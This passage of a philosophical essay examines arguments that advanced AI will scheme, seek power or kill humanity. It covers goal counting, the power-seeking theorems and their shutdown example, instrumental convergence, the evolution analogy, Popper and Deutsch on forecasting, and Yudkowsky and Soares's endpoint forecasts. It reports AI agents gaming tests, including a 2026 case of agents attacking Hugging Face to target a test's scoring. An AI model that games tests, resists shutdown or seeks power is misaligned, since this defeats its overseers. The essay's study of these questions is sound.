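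Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained system has a goal that anyone could count. They think it more accurate to say that a network learns many habits, each suited to some circumstances, and that people then describe the result as having a goal, than to picture an engine that could be given any goal, as some discussions of scheming do. Suppose a hospital has a system that asks a language model for several operation plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice suit. If it compares vastly more plans, they expect it to settle on something odd that the predictor happens to rate as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital's administrator. This is a good reason not to equate a formula inside a system with the system's goal. The reason is weaker for a system that draws up its own plans and revises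 them when they fail, because we can predict much of what such a system does by describing it as pursuing a goal.

### The choice of weights

Turning a count of goals into a probability requires deciding how much weight each goal gets, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 501 goals would each lead a system to do well in training, and that one is good and 500 are bad. If each goal has the same weight, the good one has a probability of 1/501, or about 0.2%.

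Now suppose that training favours goals with short descriptions, and give a goal that takes *n* bits to describe a weight of 2 to the power of −*n*. Let the good goal take 10 bits and each bad one 20. The good goal then has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of any single bad one, and its probability is

1,024 / (1,024 + 500) ≈ 67%.

The list of goals is the same in both calculations. If the lengths are reversed, with 20 bits for the good goal and 10 for each bad one, the good goal's probability falls to about 0.0002%. To reach 50% against 500 bad goals that all have the same length, the good goal has to be about nine bits shorter than each of them, since 2^9 is 512.

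Equal weights need a justification too. The usual one is the *principle of indifference*, which says to treat all outcomes as equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope object that the resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "a good goal" and "a bad goal" gives a 50% chance of a good goal, but listing every bad goal separately gives 0.2%. Equal weights are justified for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often.

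The philosopher Michael Huemer would keep the principle but apply it only to whatever is most basic in explaining the outcome. People could then count goals only if a system's goals explain its behaviour rather than just summarise it. So the dispute about goal slots also affects whether goals can be counted.

Description length depends on the language of the description, even though it looks more objective. The good goal would be very simple in a language that had a single short word for "what the developers meant", but in the language of arithmetic the decimals of pi would be simpler. Carlsmith discusses an argument that simplicity favours schemers, because a schemer can have any goal, including a very simple one, while a well-behaved model needs a specific and therefore more complicated one. Belrose and Pope reply that hypotheses with short descriptions are more probable only if the language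 already gives its shortest codes to the most likely hypotheses. In that case someone must know the probabilities before choosing the language.

A weighting could also come from the training process. Researchers could train many systems with different data and random starting points, and record how often each kind of goal appears. Or they could work out from theory which solutions training tends to reach. Either result would be a reason to prefer one set of weights to another. For superintelligence, they would also have to argue that these tendencies carry over to much more capable systems, and they would need a way to tell a schemer from a well-behaved model. Until someone does this, counting possible goals barely constrains the probability of a bad one.

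### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to replace intuitions about power with proofs. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total. They define the power of a state *s* as

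Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)],

where V\* is the total that an optimal policy earns starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the figure finite when γ is close to 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent can expect to do from where it stands, averaged over what it might want.

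Suppose the agent's options from state *s* include a copy of its options from state *s′*, once some states have swapped labels. Turner and colleagues prove that *s* then has at least as much power as *s′* for "most" reward functions. They also prove that, under similar conditions, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal.

"Most" here means that if the rewards in any probability distribution over reward functions are swapped between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions favour *s* as favour *s′*. In a small invented example, a very patient agent can let someone switch it off, which leaves it in one final state, or it can stay on and settle in whichever of three other states has the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of these, and staying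 on is optimal in the other 18, or 75%.

That 75% is a share of the possible assignments of reward, not the probability that a company's system will resist being switched off. Treating it as a probability requires assuming that training is about as likely to produce one assignment as another. Turner and colleagues also say less about taking power from people than many readers suppose. They prove results about keeping options open, but only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

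Thorstad's main objection is that we can't predict how an actual agent will behave from facts about what it would do if its values were rearranged. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his values for the two acts were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, and if blackmail and murder were also options, most rearrangements would make him a criminal. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random. He thinks the same would be true of a superintelligence with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data. Someone who expects alignment to be difficult will deny that training resembles an upbringing, and the theorems can't settle that disagreement because the model doesn't represent learning.

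In his other, more technical objection, he replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. In the small case above, with nine dream states in place of the single off state, the agent would go to Dreamland in 9 cases out of 12, which is again 75%. If this prediction were sound, engineers would have an easy way to make AI safe. But it surely isn't, because a sensible agent would see little difference between one way of being out of action and nine, and so the original count was no better founded. As with goals, the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities.

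### Random desires

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random. In his model, every possible world is equally likely to satisfy the agent, values above the average are as probable as values equally far below it, and knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes the others. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With *n* actions, the probability that it prefers any given one is at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 12.5% for four actions.

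He does find some biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and lead to more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first day's prize only one time in ten and otherwise wait.

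This bias differs from a drive to survive. Suppose an agent can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. It would tend to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Killing everyone might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since other people force many decisions on it. An action can also be more likely than each alternative and still be very improbable. Gallow writes that people who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

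Gallow thinks the preservation of desires has the best case of anything on Bostrom's list, but even this is disputed. Ward, Semler and a co-author argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because by then it no longer has that goal. They conclude that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals. It isn't obvious that this helps predict what agents will do. An agent deciding whether to accept a change still has its old goal, and if it plans ahead, it can see that the change will make achieving that goal less likely.

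Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles as well as certain outcomes. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random goals that aren't biased towards any outcome, but he assumes less about those goals. If one path offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take that path, even at some risk. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction on this measure, provided that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same result as if it were gone.

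Real choices are rarely so tidy, because each closes off something that another would leave open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two paths. On the first path, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster will take the first path, which guarantees that it avoids the disaster, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that cares about only one outcome will take the second path, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which path gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

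The uncertainty is smaller for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost certainly. Most agents would want such power unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. So the thesis is more useful to someone who expects one system to dominate than to someone who expects many systems to limit one another's power. Either expectation is a belief about the future of technology and politics that needs its own evidence.

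Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. If a group of friends is ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever topping anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have to fight over power only when they want different things and won't give way, so an argument from the theorem to catastrophe also needs the premise that AI systems will want things that people don't. He does not claim that the goals of real systems are random or close to it, and he leaves open whether alignment will be hard.

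### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are more powerful than people. The critical essay *unfalsifiable stories of doom* notes that they support this with an analogy to evolution by natural selection. The analogy rests on something that happened, unlike a count of goals.

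Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who like sweet food, sex and the company of their children, rather than people who want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible. Those likings helped to spread genes in the world where their ancestors lived. When people later invented contraception, they used it to have sex without having children. Training likewise favours whatever earns a good score. A system might learn to pursue something that went along with a good score in training, and once it had the means, pursue it in ways its developers would hate.

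Critics reply that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, shapes behaviour far more directly than natural selection does. Selection acts on genes, which only set out how a brain will grow and learn. It can't correct a particular desire in a living brain, and its only feedback is how many descendants an animal leaves. Gradient descent corrects the network itself after every output, on examples that developers have chosen. If evolution had corrected each person's thoughts every few seconds for a lifetime, people might well want what it selected for.

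This is a serious difference, but gradient descent directly shapes only behaviour in training. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, even if they would act quite differently elsewhere. Belrose and Pope discuss a version of this puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow Alex Rosenberg, who denies that the frog has any goal so precise. They say training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet. That may be enough for frogs, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a situation that no system has met in training, in which it is stronger than the people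 who would correct it.

Experiments with small systems have shown the effect the analogy predicts. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, where keys were plentiful, kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests in new surroundings. He replies that these systems were very simple and that no known example is nearly as misaligned as the argument requires. A language model trained on most of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

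But a system can know what people value without being motivated by it, which is the possibility the orthogonality thesis describes. An answer to a question is better evidence of understanding than of motivation. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable than the key collector, and they too targeted a test's scoring instead of doing the task. Thorstad's argument about degree is stronger, since getting around a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

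The human case also fits the forecast less closely than the analogy suggests. Most people still care a great deal about their children, so selection partly hit its target, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over everybody else. But people have together wiped out many species by using the land, without meaning them harm, which is much the kind of side effect Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

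Human evolution is a single case. It can show that a selection process may produce minds with aims other than the one it selects for, but not how often this happens or how much the aims usually differ. To conclude from this case that "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that gradient descent produces aims as far from the one it selects for as natural selection did, that those aims are deadly to people, and that later training won't correct them.

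## Whether the growth of knowledge rules out prediction

Later training will correct an AI system's dangerous aims only if researchers learn how to do it, so a forecast that it won't is partly a forecast of what people will fail to discover. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict discoveries by scientific methods, or therefore predict history. The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, goes further and denies that anyone can give probabilities. If they are right, forecasts of catastrophe and forecasts of a happy future fail for the same reason, whatever the technology.

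### Popper's argument

Popper's target was *historicism*, his name for the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, so that people who know the laws can say what will happen next. His main example was the Marxist expectation that socialism must replace capitalism. In 1957 he published a refutation in five statements, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out in full. Three of them form the core:

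1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

He also concluded that no social science can predict history as physicists predict the motion of planets, and that historicists are therefore attempting the impossible.

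The argument depends mostly on the second statement. Popper's reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who can predict a discovery in full has already made it. If someone in 1957 could have explained exactly how the internet would work, that discovery would have belonged to the knowledge of 1957.

Popper found this convincing but did not consider it a proof. He offered what he thought was one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A simple case makes this plausible. Suppose a programmer tells a computer to predict whether it will print "yes" or "no" at noon, and then to print the other word. Whatever it predicts will be wrong. Popper extended the point to whole societies, which he thought could not scientifically predict their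 own future knowledge.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed Popper's *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He also accepted Popper's point that a tiny difference in present conditions can lead to an enormous difference later, so nobody can say how precisely they would have to measure the present. Both points count against certainty. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't claim to be certain, and Popper's proof doesn't show that they are wrong to give a number.

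People who believe in laws of history often point to astronomers, who can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Popper's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes as one of the strongest arguments against historicism, is that scientific laws yield conditional predictions: if X happens, Y will follow. Astronomers can turn these into an unconditional forecast because they also know the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and because the solar system, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive. A trend cannot replace a law, because it may end when the conditions that produced it change. Popper named technical progress among the trends that people mistake for laws.

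### Some of history or all of it

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. People in the future will still know most of today's mathematics and science, so part of their knowledge is predictable. Popper would reply that he meant only knowledge that nobody has yet. It is then trivially true that nobody has it yet, but it doesn't follow that anyone will ever gain such knowledge. Similarly, a professor might tell his students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. He would be right about any question they don't know the answer to, but they might know the answer to every question in the exam.

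This objection is less damaging than it looks. It shows that Popper was wrong to claim "strictly logical reasons" for his conclusion, since he must also assume that people will go on making important discoveries. Hardly anyone would deny that, and Mises Wire considers it likely. But the assumption is itself a long-run forecast based on a trend, so Popper's argument requires at least one broad forecast of the kind it seems to forbid.

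The gap between the second statement and the third is bigger. "Nobody can predict the course of history" may mean that nobody can predict all of it, or that nobody can predict any of it, and the premises support only the first reading. Mises Wire points out that Popper could be right about discoveries while Marxists were also right that capitalism is doomed. A Popperian can answer that some discovery might save capitalism, but someone would have to show that the fate of capitalism depends on what people discover. Popper accepted this limit, saying that his argument ruled out predicting historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them.

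People can also predict the outline of a discovery without its details. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television, though none of them knew how to build a set. But broad forecasts can also be wrong. In a text on the UK Parliament's website, the astronomer Martin Rees recalls a 1930 book in which Lord Birkenhead, a former Lord Chancellor, described the world of 2030. Birkenhead imagined flying cars and babies growing in flasks, but he assumed that society would hardly change and that women would still inspire able men to heights they could never reach themselves.

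A forecast is more likely to be right when many different futures would make it true, as with the forecast that some new technology will cause a serious accident. Human extinction could happen in many ways, but a forecast of it would be false if even one community survived.

### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

Deutsch calls a claim about the future a *prediction* if it follows from a good explanation, and a *prophecy* if it claims knowledge that nobody can have yet. By a good explanation, he means one that people can't easily alter without spoiling its account of the facts. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, Deutsch gives an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. The novel includes an argument that there must be a southern continent, because icebergs break off glaciers, glaciers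 form only on land, and there are far more icebergs in the south than in the north. The argument relies on an explanation of where icebergs come from, not on how often explorers had found continents elsewhere.

Deutsch holds that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect events, as Zender quotes him. The claim about probability is his main addition to Popper. People in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power, so they did not consider it improbable. If someone had told them it was coming, they might have forecast that coal would fall out of use and the climate would stay as it was. They would have been wrong, because they could not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned many people against nuclear power.

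Deutsch therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord had called the figure rough and said it allowed for the efforts people would make as the risks grew. Deutsch does accept that astronomers can say how likely an object from the asteroid belt is to hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they can calculate this from a good explanation. He thinks nobody knows the probability for objects from further out. Frequencies indicate probabilities only when people understand the process that produces those frequencies, as with a shuffled pack of cards.

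New knowledge might affect almost anything. Deutsch says that even the orbit of Mars depends on whether people learn to move the planet and decide to do so, and that nobody can know in advance what new knowledge will affect. He still trusts astronomers' forecasts for Mars, because human life would have to change drastically before anyone could move it. He accepts that human knowledge is already changing the Earth's atmosphere and will change it more. He also praises a book from around 1970, *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, for explaining why the Soviet system had to collapse, though its date was several years too early.

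In practice, then, Deutsch allows forecasts about matters that new knowledge could affect, provided the explanation is good enough. That is sensible, but it means he can't dismiss a forecast of AI catastrophe as prophecy just because future discoveries could change the outcome. He has to show that its explanation is poor. The people who make such forecasts think they have a good explanation, and their arguments about AI systems' goals and training have to be judged on their merits.

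### Whether bets reveal a probability

One way to challenge Deutsch is to make him bet. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a fusion power station is supplying electricity to homes in 2060. He must name a price, and someone else then decides whether to buy the ticket from him at that price or sell it to him. If he names $5, he may have to sell the ticket very cheaply, and if he names $95 he may have to buy it at great expense. If he settles on $30, he seems to have given fusion a probability of about 30%, whatever he says about prophecy. (The idea is older than modern decision theory. Walker found Kant using bets to measure how strongly people believe something.)

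A follower of Popper can reply that the price is a fact about the person who named it. Deutsch thinks probability is a feature of the pack of cards, and that it is "a terrible mistake" to treat it as a feature of how people think about the cards. The rule of the bet also forces the bettor to name a single price. If he could refuse, he might buy the ticket for anything under $10, sell it for anything over $60 and decline every offer in between, which would reveal only a very wide range. Bets on human extinction are also flawed because nobody could collect the winnings.

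Both sides are partly right. People who have to act will often act as if they had a credence, or at least a range of credences, and Deutsch's doubts do not change that. But making a bet doesn't provide the grounds that would turn a credence into knowledge, since someone could name $30 after studying reactors or on a whim and make the same bet.

Deutsch's way to decide without probabilities is to act on the best explanation once its rivals have failed under criticism. He stays off the motorway, for example, because the best explanation is that a car would hit him. This works well when one explanation has clearly beaten the others, but none has in the dispute about AI, so people who follow his advice are left with something like the agnosticism of the economist Tyler Cowen.

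### Michelson, Rees and the bias towards pessimism

Deutsch also claims that prophecy is biased towards pessimism. People can see today's problems but not future solutions, so they imagine a future full of unsolved problems. Malthus's forecast of hunger is one example. Deutsch gives another, a speech by the physicist Albert Michelson at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago in 1894. Michelson said that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws, that the chance of anyone replacing them was "exceedingly remote", and that future discoveries would be in the sixth decimal place. Within about thirty years physicists had developed relativity and quantum theory.

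Deutsch argues that Michelson could judge the prospects of physics only by the physics of 1894. The idea of an expanding universe, for example, had never occurred to him, so he couldn't have considered how likely it was. Deutsch seems right about what Michelson could not have known, but Michelson could still have made a better forecast. Physicists had abandoned well-established theories before, and he could have said that they would probably do so again, in ways he couldn't describe. His mistake was to give almost no probability to discoveries he hadn't imagined, which is a reason to give them more probability rather than to stop using probabilities.

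The speech is also weak evidence of pessimism about human welfare. Michelson underestimated how much physicists had left to discover, but he did not predict a disaster. The physics he failed to imagine led to both nuclear weapons and new medical scanners, so a more accurate forecast of discoveries would not necessarily have been more cheerful.

Deutsch's other example is Rees, who published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Rees claimed less than the book's subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, which suggests even odds of extinction. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) quotes the book as giving odds "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation" will survive the century. In Edge's *What are you optimistic about?* (2007), Rees described his figure as a 50% chance that civilisation would reach 2100 "without a disastrous setback", which is a weaker claim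 because a civilisation can survive such a setback. He told an interviewer for Vision that he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. The title is also more definite than he intended, because his publisher deleted the question mark he had put at the end, according to CSER's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman*.

Correcting the outcome doesn't explain how Rees arrived at the number. He wrote on Edge that he had "guessed" it, and Deutsch is entitled to say that nobody could calculate such a figure. The case gives weaker support to Deutsch's claim about pessimism. The century isn't over, so nobody knows whether Rees was too gloomy, and many of Rees's colleagues thought a catastrophe more likely than he did.

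If forecasts leaned towards pessimism, forecasters could correct for it. Someone who learns that her estimates of disaster are usually too high can lower them until she no longer knows in which direction they are wrong, and she then has a forecast again. Deutsch could reply that knowing the direction of an error does not reveal its size, since if 50% is too high, the right figure might be 40% or 1%. That is true, but "less than 50%" is still a claim about probability, and his account rules out such claims. It is hard to see how an estimate can be too pessimistic if there is no better estimate to compare it with.

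He might mean only that gloomy forecasts have failed more often than hopeful ones, but he distrusts such frequencies unless somebody can explain them. His explanation is that people can't foresee future solutions, but the same is true of future dangers.

### New dangers and new remedies

In a 2003 article, Rees traced the dangers mainly to knowledge that people had recently gained or would soon gain. He feared airborne engineered viruses and a time when a single disaffected person might have the destructive power once held by the leaders of nuclear states. Someone who reasons this way takes the growth of knowledge into account, but expects it to create problems faster than people can solve them.

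Deutsch expects the opposite, and his reasons are clearest in his reply to Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing beads from an urn, where a white bead is a beneficial discovery and a black one destroys civilisation. He argues that if people keep drawing, they will eventually draw a black bead, unless they adopt extraordinary policing or world government. Deutsch objects that every white bead reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge also protects people against dangers they don't yet know about.

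The chance of survival depends heavily on whether discoveries change the danger of later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each draw carries a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of surviving 500 draws is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further draws. If each white bead instead makes the next draw 1% less dangerous than the last, so that the chances of disaster run 1%, 0.99%, 0.9801% and so on, the chance of surviving never falls below about 37%, however many draws people make. If each white bead reduces the danger by 2%, that minimum is about 61%. But if discoveries make later ones more dangerous, for instance by making weapons cheaper, survival is even less likely than in Bostrom's version.

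Deutsch is right that Bostrom's conclusion does not follow from the urn alone. But to justify a hopeful conclusion instead, he would have to know how future discoveries will change the danger, and by his own principles nobody can know that. He argues from history that many past civilisations perished because they lacked a little more knowledge, such as how to prevent plagues or irrigate fields, and that none perished from having too much scientific knowledge. But no earlier civilisation could have made an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon, so their history can't show how often people survive such inventions. He also says that far more people could work on defences than on weapons, but he concedes that too few are working on defences against artificial pandemics.

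The underlying disagreement is about people. When Deutsch and Rees debated these questions in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics. Deutsch treats political failure as one more lack of knowledge. Even if Deutsch is right, people may not gain that knowledge soon enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### What survives the argument

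Popper and Deutsch give good reasons to distrust any unconditional long-range forecast, hopeful or gloomy, whose truth depends on what people will discover. When Walker reminded Deutsch of a passage in his own book about humans achieving immortality within a few lifetimes, Deutsch said that if he had put a date on it, it was a prophecy and he should not have written it. His claim on Edge that solutions are always possible is not a forecast that people will find them, and in a passage printed by New York Moves he attributes failures to not knowing enough "in time". Assuring the public that researchers will make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it is also prophecy.

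The argument includes no threshold for what counts as "long-range". Next month's discoveries are as unknown as next century's, but there will be fewer of them and they will have less time to change anything. New discoveries are therefore less likely to make a ten-year forecast wrong than a hundred-year one, though they still could if the field is changing quickly, as AI is.

Forecasts that rest on physical law are much safer. Rees imagines extraterrestrials watching the solar system. They could confidently predict that in about six billion years the Sun will swell and destroy whatever is left on the Earth's surface, but they could hardly have predicted radio, rockets or the sudden rise in carbon dioxide. Deutsch told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he agrees no discovery can remove the limits set by the laws of physics. But people may be mistaken about what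 those laws are, as Michelson's speech illustrates. Physical law also seldom settles questions about catastrophe, since it permits both an engineered plague and the vaccine that would stop it.

Popper also said explicitly that social scientists may still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and test their theories that way. Soares's estimate of a more than 50% chance of extinction within ten years is unconditional, so it depends on what engineers and governments learn in that time. The thesis of his book with Yudkowsky is less vulnerable to Popper's argument because it applies only if superintelligence is built by something like present methods. If researchers discover a much safer method and everyone uses it, that condition is not met, so the thesis is not refuted.

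A conditional forecast still needs an explanation or a law that connects the condition to the result, and the evidence about training does not yet provide a strong one. The condition also limits only how people build the system, not what is discovered afterward. A superintelligence would make discoveries of its own, and people might make others while trying to contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that everyone would die whatever those discoveries were.

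## Predicting the outcome without predicting the path

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would invent. They deny that this matters, because people can sometimes know how something will end without knowing any of the steps. A claim that names a final outcome but leaves open how it comes about is an *endpoint forecast*. People usually defend such forecasts by arguing either that nearly every path leads to the same outcome, or that a disaster will eventually happen if the danger never goes away.

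### Hard calls and easy calls

In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, from the introduction to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. If you buy a lottery ticket tomorrow, predicting the numbers you pick or the numbers drawn is a hard call, but it is an easy call that you will almost certainly not win. Similarly, nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after you drop it into hot water, but the cube will melt. They write that successful forecasters look for "aspects of the future that become easy calls when viewed from the right angle".

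They leave a good deal on the hard side. Adler, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review by a former OpenAI employee, points out that they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new kind of technology, or by what steps it would kill people. Their easy call is that everyone will die if anyone builds it by methods like today's. Adler describes easy calls as claims about an equilibrium, a state that a system settles into whatever route it takes. Another of the book's examples is Stockfish, a chess program. It will beat you, though you can't say with which moves. (If you could always say, you would play as well as it does.)

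Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found about a dozen examples, one of which had failed. When an airliner broke up in the air in 1972 with the flight attendant Vesna Vulović aboard, anyone would have predicted her death. She lived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her in their last chapter as a ray of hope. One such failure does little harm to the idea, since a call can be easy without being certain. It is harder to tell an easy call from one that only feels easy. On Quirk's reading, a good futurist gets a very high percentage of the easy calls right. To apply that standard, someone would have to write the calls down beforehand and count all the failures, which a list of examples from a book defending easy calls doesn't do.

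### What makes a call easy

We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because we know the odds. If players pick six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, so each has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning. We can calculate this because the organisers publish the rules and use a machine that gives every ball the same chance. Uncertainty alone would not support the prediction, though Yudkowsky and Soares write as if it did. Someone who found a ticket for an unknown foreign lottery, with no idea how many tickets win, could not predict that it would lose.

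It is safe to predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose, but not that every ticket will lose when millions are sold. If 14 million people each buy one ticket with random numbers, and each ticket has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is about 63%.

A forecaster can easily predict whether the ice cube will melt by using a tested theory and rough measurements of how much ice and heat there is. Melting a gram of ice takes about as much heat as a gram of water gives off in cooling by 80°C. A 20-gram cube at freezing point will therefore melt in 200 grams of water at 80°C, which has to cool by only 8 degrees to supply the heat. But only about 75 grams of a 300-gram block will melt in 100 grams of water at 60°C.

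Yudkowsky and Soares say of physics that "we know where almost all paths lead". This claim relies on counting paths, and the count is sound for ice melting in a glass. Given the heat in the glass, the ice has melted in nearly all the possible arrangements of the molecules, and more than a century of experiments supports giving those arrangements equal weight. Nobody has comparable grounds for assigning weights to the goals that an AI system might acquire.

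Two commenters on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post about the plans of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, argued about the same comparison. One cited Stockfish and chemical reactions, whose final stable states chemists can predict more easily than the unstable states in between. The other accepted the chemistry example, because theory and experiment both give strong reasons to expect an equilibrium, but had not yet seen a compelling argument that artificial general intelligence would lead to any particular equilibrium.

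That objection seems right to me, and chemistry supplies another. Graphite is the stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, so diamonds are turning into graphite, but too slowly to matter in practice. Even a correct forecast of the endpoint may give people no information about the next thousand years.

### The chess engine

The call about Stockfish depends on neither a law of nature nor a fair draw. People can make it because chess players and programs have played an enormous number of recorded games, from which organisers calculate ratings. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

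expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. By the Elo formula, Magnus Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about one point in a hundred games, most likely from two draws. This figure is rough because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines, but Carlsen would still almost certainly lose the match.

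The formula applies to games in which both sides start with the same pieces and nobody can change the rules. A big enough handicap reverses the result, so predicting the winner requires knowing the starting position as well as the players' skill. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down, but an ordinary player would beat any engine that had only its king and three pawns.

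Some positions are also impossible to win. The same post describes one in which White has extra pieces but no way through Black's defences. A human sees at once that it is a draw, while Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until the game is about to end under the rule that limits play to fifty moves without progress. The post takes this as a warning that an AI system could defeat humanity without being better at everything, since Stockfish beats everyone despite misjudging positions like this. The warning is fair, but the position also shows that no amount of skill will win a game that the rules make unwinnable. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes both points about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in under a day and then beat Stockfish decisively. The post predicts that AlphaZero would beat all the world's grandmasters even if they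 worked together on one move a day, and concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

The players' goals in chess are also fixed in advance. Programmers built Stockfish to win, and the rules make one side's win the other side's loss. So the analogy can at most support the claim that a superintelligence would win a fight, not that there would be one.

### Could and would

Nobody has odds for superintelligence, a tested theory of how it would behave, or a record of earlier cases. Yudkowsky and Soares rely instead on contests between unequal opponents, comparing humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns or a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, uses the example of a five-year-old with glue all over his hands who can't work out how his mother knows who spilled it. Any plan he makes to lock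 her in a room will fail for reasons he has never thought of, and the reviewer expects human plans to contain a superintelligence to fail in the same way.

These cases are good evidence that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity if its advantage were that large. But they are less uniform than chess results. The Spanish conquered the Aztecs with the help of smallpox and many thousands of local allies. The United States had far better weapons than North Vietnam but failed to win, partly because its leaders were unwilling to do everything those weapons allowed. Nearly all parents could kill their small children but don't want to. In each case, something besides which side was stronger mattered to the result.

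Quirk accepts that AI systems will greatly exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. He is less persuaded that it would decide to, or that it wouldn't serve its makers. Adler's summary of the book shows how much lies between "could" and "would". He finds three claims in it:

- A superintelligence built by today's techniques would have goals that its makers did not intend.
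- It could achieve those goals best without thriving humans.
- It would be capable enough to get its way, whatever reasonable precautions people took.

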